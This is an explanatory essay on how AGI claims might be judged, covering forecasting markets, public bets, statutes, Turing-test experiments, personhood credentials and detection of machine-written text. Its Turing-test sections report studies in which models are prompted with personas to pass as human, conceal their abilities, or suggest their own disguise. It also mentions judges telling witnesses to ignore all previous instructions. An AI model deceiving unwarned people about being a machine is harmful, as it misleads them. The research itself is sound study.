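Both questions are still open. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. By June 2026 it had slipped by a year and a half, to 23 June 2028, although AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. The forecasters may have come to doubt that anyone would run the old tests. Later in 2026 the median was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The general AI date has barely changed since February 2025, when the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030.

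Manifold users have noticed the trade-off too. The market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied partly on agreement among "industry experts". One user bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

### A Turing test that takes 24 hours

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that none would. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts about AI, took the other side. The money will go to the winner's chosen charity.

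Turing left many details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own rules. A committee appoints three judges and three people for the machine to compete with, whom the judges must not know. Each judge then chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 in total, according to the terms in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

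*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules under which the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

If a machine imitated people so well that the judges could only guess, the rankings would be random, and the machine would satisfy the ranking rule only somewhat more than half the time. A real person in its place would do no better. The rules allow more than one trial, so such a machine would probably pass eventually, but repeated attempts would also make a slightly worse machine more likely to pass by luck.

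In June 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil did not claim victory. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, and that he predicted a long period of dubious claims. The bet's written rules made this claim easier to reject because they require two-hour interviews. GPT-4.5's success in 2025 also came from much shorter conversations than the bet requires. The bet remains open, and nobody appears to have staged the full 24 hours of interviews.

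### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives.
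3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
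8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do, so AI must complete at least two from the hardest group. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so a machine that fails may still be at human level by most standards.

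The bet handles untried tasks better than the Metaculus questions do, because its judges can count a task nobody has attempted if it is feasible with modest resources, say a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task like *Montezuma's Revenge* couldn't delay the verdict just because no company cared about it. But the judges must then estimate what a system could do. "Pulitzer-caliber" is vague, so they will also need their "broad discretion" to apply it. "Bug-free" is too strict, because one harmless bug in 10,000 lines would technically be a failure, and professional programmers rarely avoid that.

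The wording on proofs shows how hard it is to make a criterion exact. The original version covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis discussed a narrower test, requiring an AI to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers could rely only on results already in computer-checked libraries or traceable to them by reading at most N extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left N to be announced.

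In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That forecast is now too old to be much use. OpenAI has since disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that, according to the company, an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. If the proof survives independent scrutiny, it bears directly on the tenth task and arguably on the ninth. But the bet is not meant to be won by ten completely separate systems each doing one task, so the judges may have to decide how much two related models can share the credit.

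The bet is still undecided. Marcus cited the ten tasks in September 2026 in reply to a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had arrived. He was entitled to use them because he had published them well beforehand, although Huang had never accepted them.

### Laws that mention AGI

A statutory definition of AGI would carry more authority than a bet, but it is unclear whether any statute in force has one. The most obvious place to look is the US defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI, and LawAI notes that its remit includes AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarises the committee's duties as developing policies for adopting AI, assessing where the technology is heading and analysing risks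 and adversaries, but includes no definition of AGI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

A definition would matter little to this committee, which has the same work to do whether or not AGI exists. *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", whereas the act refers to "Artificial Intelligence Futures". The choice of name suggests that Congress preferred a broad remit.

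Fixing the definition in advance would matter more for a proposal listed in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), under which the Pentagon's annual report on China's military would assess the country's progress toward AGI. Two analysts could send Congress opposite conclusions about China if one used the economic definition and the other used Chollet's.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a similar-sounding term, "general-purpose AI model", as a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI, but the act's definition does not measure models against humans, and many ordinary language models qualify.

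The act applies the strictest duties to models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does so if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Regulators can check that figure, but it becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing. The act therefore also lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold, which again requires the judgement that the threshold was meant to replace.

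### Would agreed criteria end the dispute?

Agreeing on criteria beforehand would settle some arguments about AGI, but not all. Kapor's and Kurzweil's heirs could read the rules of the bet and work out which charity gets the money. A forecaster who had signed a list of criteria could not quietly replace it with a harder one after a machine had met it.

Two people can agree on how to settle a bet without agreeing on what AGI is. Marcus and Brundage said only that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" for the "G" in AGI. If a machine succeeded, Marcus could pay up and still deny that it was AGI, perhaps because it couldn't learn a new job. He wouldn't be contradicting himself, though he would need to explain why the evidence was misleading.

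Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* bet on whether the system that eventually meets the "general" criteria will fall short of what the market's creator is comfortable calling AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that it would. The market had only seven traders and used play money, so the price is weak evidence about the future, but the market does show that people can accept a criterion for one purpose while expecting it to fail for another.

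Agreement is also hardest to get where it would be most useful. Someone who cares about jobs and someone who cares about learning efficiency would want different items on the list. To agree on one, they would have to settle their disagreement about AGI first or leave it out of the bet. Even a list that everyone accepted would have gaps of the kind Waismann described. For example, the SAT criterion, written in 2020, included a limit on training data that unexpectedly became almost impossible to check.

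Some of these gaps can be fixed. Litt's objection led to a better test because he raised it before the judges had a result, when neither side knew whom the change would help. Regular revisions of that kind would keep criteria up to date, although people would have to keep the old versions to judge old forecasts.

For many practical decisions, it is better to leave AGI out of the criterion, as OpenAI and Microsoft eventually did. A government that wants to help workers if AI takes their jobs can make the help depend on unemployment. American law already does this for extended unemployment benefits, which become available in a state when its unemployment rate is high enough, whatever the cause.

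## Telling a person from a machine in conversation

Several of the bets and forecasting questions about AGI include a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages with both. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game instead of trying to determine directly whether machines can think from how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think". He considered that approach absurd because the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll.

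### Turing's criterion and Turing's forecast

Turing's game starts with a man and a woman who sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator exchanges typed messages with both and then has to say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

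Turing's criterion compares the machine's success with a man's success at passing for a woman, so it sets no time limit or required success rate. Readers of Turing's paper disagree about whether the machine should imitate a woman or just a human being, but in nearly all modern experiments it imitates a human being.

Later in the same paper, Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Judges who are right 70% of the time do much better than chance, so a machine could fulfil the forecast and still fail the criterion. The organisers of the 2014 event in London used the forecast as a pass mark when they announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) also describes fooling people more than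 30% of the time as the traditional threshold for passing.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely than most tests. It reports 37 games between a man and a woman and 37 between a person and GPT-4-Turbo, all played at a university in New Zealand with no time limit. The interrogators were wrong in 21 of the man-woman games, which is about what guessing would produce, but in only one of the games with the machine. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed Turing's criterion, which requires the machine to mislead interrogators about as often as the man does.

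Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other researchers have reported passes because of short time limits. Their own interrogators usually took longer than five minutes, but the length of a game did not predict whether they were right. The machine they tested is at least as likely to explain the different results. It was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, and its prompt told it to answer in formal language, which students rarely use when they chat.

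### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) made the best-known claim that a machine has passed the Turing test, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In a three-party test, a judge chats with a human and a machine at once and says which is the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw the two chats side by side and had up to five minutes. The machine's replies arrived after a delay based on their length, so speed would not give it away. A typical conversation was only eight messages long.

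Jones and Bergen prompted every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it details of the game and some recent news. In some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. The table shows each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

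| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

To see whether more time would help the judges, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 online participants, who had to chat for 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59% and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA's fell to 17%.

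The persona made such a difference that a critic might credit the result to the person who wrote it. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They concede that the models did not work out for themselves what would make them seem human, even though they were told in the prompt that they were in a Turing test.

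### What a win rate means

GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games, or 73%. If the judges had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have been guessing, and it would have won about 127 games, give or take 16. They must have been responding to some real difference between the machine and the people, but they took it for a sign of being human, so reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time.

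Jones and Bergen anticipate this objection and answer that people also differ from each other. If two people competed as witnesses, the judges might consistently prefer one of them because of her personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that she wasn't human. This is a good defence of the claim that the judges couldn't identify the human, but it doesn't show that the machine converses just as people do.

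Even a win rate of exactly 50% wouldn't show that judges can't tell the machine from a person. Suppose that only the human witnesses make typing errors. Half of the judges treat errors as a sign of a person, and the other half treat them as a sign of a machine imitating one. The first group is always right and the second is always wrong, so the average is 50% even though every judge has noticed the difference.

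A judge can fail to tell a person from a machine because the text contains no information about who wrote it, or because the judge misses or misreads that information. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. In the study, 3,824 people saw pairs of short written answers to questions about characters in a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model. The models also judged the same kind of pairs. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than people's, and GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the machine's or the human's. It therefore did better than chance when looking for the machine's answer and much worse than chance when looking for the human's. Length was informative in both tasks, but in the second GPT-4 treated it as a sign of the wrong author.

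Something similar seems to have happened to Jones and Bergen's judges, because their transcripts contained evidence of which witness was the machine. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of these transcripts to various programs. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, picked out the human conversation 89% of the time. The original judges were right on 55% of the same pairs, and on only 40% when the machine had a persona. GPTZero did about as well whether or not the machine had a persona.

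Language models were better judges than people, but the persona misled them too. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time overall, 96% when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one. Language models also made different mistakes from GPTZero, which did little better than chance against ELIZA, whereas Opus recognised ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues note that the best judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen those models' writing during training. These judges might do worse against newer systems.

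A score of 50% has a different meaning in a two-party test, where the judge talks to one witness at a time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 50% of games, but took real people for humans in only 66%. Since the judges were suspicious of everyone, GPT-4's score should be compared with 66%, and it fell short of that.

### Later tests

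All of Jones and Bergen's games were in English, and their participants came from the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because models learn from far less Finnish text than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Their participants sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and compared the two answers. Each asked roughly five questions, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

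This time the researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest the persona prompt instead of writing it themselves. It recommended short answers, small hesitations, forgotten details and occasional sarcasm, and advised against lists and constant friendly agreement. This newer model could therefore work out what would make it seem human, at least when asked. It did get some help, because the software gave it the length of the human's answer to match.

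Thirty-six games are too few to show that the judges were only guessing. They were right in 17 of the 33 games in which they reached a verdict, so the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy is about 34% to 69%. This rules out accuracy near the 97% of Temtsin and colleagues' interrogators, but not accuracy of 60% or even 65%. If the judges' true accuracy were 60%, an experiment with 36 clear verdicts would find a significant difference from guessing only about one time in six. It would take about 200 games to find one four times out of five. The Finnish result does just about meet the standard in Turing's forecast, because it makes an accuracy of 70% or more unlikely.

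Speech was much harder for machines, at least in 2025. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds between volunteers and nine systems that listen and speak, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an online game, 397 people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human. They judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' words made nearly as much sense as people's. They were recognizable mainly by their delivery, such as regular rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, and a lack of "um"s and audible breaths. These faults have little to do with intelligence, and engineers may have fixed some of them since.

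Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a machine the harder task of imitating one particular person to his friends. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro access to ten years of Wellyanto's private messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. In ten rounds, a friend chatted with the machine and with another friend imitating Wellyanto, and had to say which was really him. The friends chose the machine seven times. In 20 other rounds, the machine competed with Wellyanto himself, and the friends correctly chose him 13 times.

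Both results are consistent with guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the seven rounds out of ten is 40% to 89%, so the experiment doesn't establish that the machine was better at imitating Wellyanto than his friends were. The task was also hard without a machine, since groups of friends who played the same game among themselves recognised the real person in only 17 of 30 rounds.

Bouleimen and colleagues tested whether 203 people could tell real group discussions on Reddit from language-model imitations with the same number of comments. The readers saw the two side by side and identified the real one 61% of the time. They were right more often when the imitation came from GPT-4o (66%) than from Llama 3 (56%), perhaps because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be a polished assistant. This was an easier test for the models than a live chat because the readers could not ask questions.

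### Which cues work

Jones and Bergen classified what their judges asked about and the reasons the judges gave for their verdicts. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love, so they can easily produce another.

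The most accurate judges said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges in other ways too. Judges were especially reliable when the reason they gave was how a witness handled questions, for instance by always asking one back, or that the witness did not know something any AI should know.

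Informal writing is a much less reliable sign of a human than people think. Sixteen of the Finnish judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 judgements, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In earlier games of this kind, where people pretended to belong to a group they were not part of, language was the best way to catch them. The Finnish judges did somewhat better when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or on what they knew about how language models behave.

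Wellyanto's friends knew how he wrote, but the machine could copy his style. When they became suspicious, it was often because the machine overdid the imitation. One friend complained of too many emojis, and another noticed that "Yo bruh" had appeared three times in the same format. The machine also rarely challenged anyone. One friend insulted it and got no reaction, whereas the real Wellyanto "would've pushed back".

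Useful cues can also go out of date. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a simple statistical model given a dozen features of the text, such as length and punctuation, could tell GPT-4's answers from people's 98% of the time and GPT-5's 93%. Length was the best cue for GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, and punctuation and typing errors became more informative. The human judges made little use of these newer cues, and their performance fell much further than the statistical model's.

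### Shared experience, longer contact and expertise

Jones and Bergen's undergraduates were better judges than the online participants. Against LLaMa with a persona, the undergraduates were right 55% of the time and the online participants 35%. A university statement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggests that UC San Diego students could draw on shared experiences and details of campus life. This may be part of the explanation, but the students did better with nearly every kind of question, including ones unrelated to campus. They still judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over a fellow student, in 69% of games.

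Shared experience probably helps more when it is specific. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. One of Wellyanto's friends recognised him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The rules of that game discouraged players from asking personal questions such as what someone had given them for their birthday. Outside an experiment, a doubtful friend can ask such questions, and an impostor without access to messages containing the answers would have to guess.

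The evidence on longer contact is mixed. LLaMa's win rate with online participants was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the 15-minute ones, using the same persona. The extra time may have helped the judges, but the gap could easily be due to chance, and they still did no better than guessing. Comparing GPT-5's 59% with GPT-4.5's 73% can't isolate the effect of length because the models are different. Hager and colleagues found no steady improvement with length when people or programs judged the transcripts, and Bouleimen and colleagues' readers were most accurate on discussions of eight comments and close to chance on those of sixteen. None of these experiments lasted for weeks. One that did would better test whether a machine remembers what it was told and stays consistent.

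Familiarity with AI helped in some tests. In the speech game, accuracy rose from 64% among the people least familiar with AI to 79% among the most familiar. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people who often used chatbots were better at finding GPT-5's answer but no better at finding the human's. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using them often. They did not recruit specialists, so their results don't show whether a professional could learn to tell people from machines reliably.

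### Judges who don't know they are judging

In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, but people who chat with a stranger online have no such warning. Wellyanto's friends had not been told that a machine would play, and believed that every player was a person. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 said they had suspected it, and the question may have prompted some of these answers. The friends had also spent the whole session looking for an impostor, so someone chatting casually would probably notice even less.

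People who haven't been warned that they might be talking to a machine are also unlikely to use the methods that work best, such as typing nonsense or ordering the other party to ignore their instructions. These are reasonable in an experiment but rude to a stranger who is probably a person.

Warning everybody also has a drawback, because suspicious judges accuse real people. In the 2023 two-party test, judges wrongly labelled 34% of the human witnesses as machines. If equally suspicious people talked to 1,000 accounts on a website, of which 50 were machines as convincing as the best version of GPT-4 in that test, they would catch 25 of the machines but also accuse 323 of the 950 humans. About 93% of their accusations would be false.

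People often fail to recognise a machine in conversation, even when they know they might be talking to one. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) summarises an online game called "Human or Not?", in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. Players correctly identified their partner 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

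### A test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is now a test of humanlikeness more than of intelligence. It measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human and avoids the judge's idea of a machine. Their clearest evidence is that ELIZA, which understands nothing, did about as well as GPT-4o. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was unhelpful or sarcastic, and one reasoned that an AI would not "be so rude".

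Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry, all of which would have been hard for a machine in 1950. Today a witness who answers hard questions quickly looks suspicious, so a capable model has to hide its abilities. The persona prompts instructed the models to do almost the opposite of what an exam rewards. A model that failed because it had no such prompt might therefore be more capable than one that passed.

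Jones and Bergen don't accept that the models passed through superficial tricks alone. To win half of its games, a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with, and slang would not be enough if its replies made no sense. This is right, but it sets only a minimum for the machine's abilities, and a few minutes of small talk don't require much. Segersven and Henttonen conclude more narrowly from their own test that passing shows a machine can be taken for a member of one community.

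The result also depends on the judges' beliefs, which can change while the machine stays the same. If Finns learned that models write good colloquial Finnish, ChatGPT 5.2 might start to lose. So when a forecasting question requires a machine to pass a Turing test, the answer depends partly on how much people will have learned about machines by then.

### Proof of personhood

Conversation doesn't reliably distinguish people from machines, so some researchers want people to prove they are human by other means. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are.

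First an issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It could inspect a passport or scan an iris. The applicant's phone then stores a secret code that the issuer has digitally signed. When a website requests proof, the phone uses a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it holds a validly signed code without revealing the code. The phone also uses the code to generate a pseudonym for that website. Anyone who comes back gets the same pseudonym, so they can't pose as many different people there. Their pseudonyms on other websites are different, so the websites can't combine their records to track one person.

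Such a credential establishes that a real person enrolled, and that each account on a website belongs to a different credential holder. This would be most useful against large-scale deception, because someone who wanted to run 10,000 fake accounts would need the credentials of 10,000 people.

People give up the most privacy at enrolment, when they have to show somebody their documents or let a machine scan their body. If their iris data leaks, they can't replace it as they would a password. World, a company-backed project that Sam Altman co-founded, issues a similar credential after an iris scan, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to temporarily stop collecting such data there. Even if the cryptography works perfectly, the issuer may know who has applied. If most websites required a credential, people without documents could be shut out, and a government that issued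 the credentials could silence its critics by refusing them one.

A credential also can't show who is typing. Its holder might paste in a model's replies, let an AI agent run the account or rent the credential to a stranger. A website could ask for a face scan at the start of every conversation, but someone could pass the scan and then let a model write the messages. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that platforms may also need a way to verify that an AI is authorised to act for its owner. The other party still wouldn't know whether a person had written a given message, but they would know that someone had authorised the AI to send it.

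## Telling human work from machine work

A teacher marking an essay or a customer buying a picture usually has to judge the finished work without questioning whoever made it. People sometimes argue that AI has reached human level because nobody can tell its work from a person's. Anyone who argues this has to specify who tried to tell them apart, because ordinary readers may be guessing about a text that an experienced reader or a program would identify correctly.

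### What ordinary judges can tell

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people judged whether a person or an AI had made something. The table shows some of them.

| Product | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 60 trainee teachers | 50% right |
| Surgical research papers | 20 surgeons | 54% right |
| Stories in Hungarian | 576 readers | 66% right |
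| Application statements for a physiotherapy course | 2 raters of applicants | 97% and 99% right |
| Korean speech | 36 native listeners | 75% right |
| Realistic pictures of landscapes and buildings | 104 adults | Recognised 64% of the AI pictures |
| Human faces | 166 adults | Below chance |

Ramos's conclusion that people generally do no better than chance is a little too strong, because the review tested for this using the number of judges as the sample size, regardless of how many items each one judged. By that test, even the two physiotherapy raters did not beat chance. But larger studies also found that many people performed close to chance, especially with text. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above chance, compared with three of seven for images and all three for voices.

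Averages can also hide differences between AI systems. The adults recognised 64% of the AI pictures overall, but only 29% of those from one image generator, FLUX.1-dev.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 people rated human and machine news texts almost identically. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 98% of the texts came from machines, leaving few human texts for comparison, and none came from a model newer than GPT-4o. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. If each participant judged at least five texts, there should be more than 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

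There is less research on music and code. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos announced that 97% of 9,000 people couldn't tell AI music from human music. Each person heard three songs, and the 97% appears to include everyone who misjudged even one. By that standard, 87.5% of people guessing at random would fail too. For code, Marc Oedingen and colleagues (2024) found that untrained people did no better than chance at telling whether ChatGPT had written a program. A trained classifier was right about 98% of the time, so the programs contained plenty of evidence that the people couldn't use.

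### Readers who use language models

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times*. A language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, with similar target lengths.

Four of the nine readers never used language models for writing. Judging 60 articles, they flagged 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones, so they were more or less guessing. Yet they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five, who frequently wrote or edited with language models, flagged 93% of the machine articles and 4% of the human ones in the same set. They then judged 240 more articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300.

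Nobody had trained the five frequent users or told them which answers were right. They knew which words and article structures models overuse, while the inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine.

Russell and colleagues' group of five readers was small and hand-picked. One of the first readers they tried was nearly perfect, so they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The majority vote also masked individual failures. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles written by OpenAI's o1-Pro, then a new kind of reasoning model. A single frequent user is therefore much less reliable than the vote.

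Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with the models of late 2026, so the figure of one in 300 may no longer hold. But there is good evidence that programs, at least, can still recognise current models' writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the earlier study, gave language models one text at a time and asked who had written it. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised all of the fully human texts and 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

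Recognition has improved as well. On the same sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about the prose only 55% of the time. Having seen the test material in training doesn't seem to explain the newer models' success, because two of them did almost as well on stories that appeared after their training data ended.

Human and machine stories differ in their narrative choices as well as their wording. *StoryScope* (2026) compares human stories with stories that five language models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. A classifier that used only narrative choices kept over 97% of the performance of one that also used style. An experienced reader might therefore still recognise a machine's plot after models stop overusing certain words, but that would need testing.

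### "Which is better?" is a different question

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked people to distinguish poems by famous poets from ChatGPT's imitations. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the imitations because they were easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of the real poems for incoherence by a machine.

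Preferences also depend on the reader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three AI models and writers from leading American writing programmes imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, 516 college-educated readers preferred the AI's writing about 57% of the time, but 28 readers trained as writers preferred it only about 27% of the time. After ChatGPT was trained further on each author's complete works, the two figures rose to 70% and 58%.

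Readers in that experiment didn't have to identify the human passage. A reader may prefer a passage while knowing that a machine wrote it, and a machine that perfectly imitated a mediocre writer would pass as human but write mediocre prose. Preferring a machine's 450-word passage also doesn't show that the machine could write a good novel or that its work would satisfy a client.

Suspicion can affect ratings too. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 real essays each. The researchers didn't know who had written the essays, so they used GPTZero to label them as AI or human. An officer would rate an AI essay as more likely to be AI than a human essay about 70% of the time. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and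 GPTZero's label.

### The limit on any detector

A detector usually gives each text a score and flags it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more machine texts but also flags more human ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and measure the area under the curve (the AUROC). This area equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The admissions officers' 70% was an AUROC of 0.70.

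The best possible AUROC depends on how much machine and human texts differ. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference. It is the largest gap between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that have any one property, however complicated. If the most revealing property occurs in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts, TV is 0.2.

Being flagged by a particular detector is also a property of a text. The share of machine texts that a detector flags can therefore exceed the share of human texts that it flags by at most TV:

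share caught ≤ share wrongly flagged + TV

On the graph, the best curve this allows starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays level. The part of the unit square above the curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from 1 gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts could catch at most 21% of machine texts. These limits apply to human judges as well as to programs.

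Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues derived this limit in 2023 and argued that detection would become unreliable as models came to write more like people. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the limit is different for many short texts than for one. Suppose a certain turn of phrase appears in 60% of a machine's sentences and 40% of a person's, and a detector flags any text in which most sentences contain that phrase.

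| Sentences examined | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for detection grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV (total variation distance) measures the difference between human and machine writing. Halving that difference therefore requires about four times as much text, and if TV were zero, no amount of text would help. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. Sentences in one essay share a topic and an author, so each extra sentence would help a real detector less than the calculation implies.

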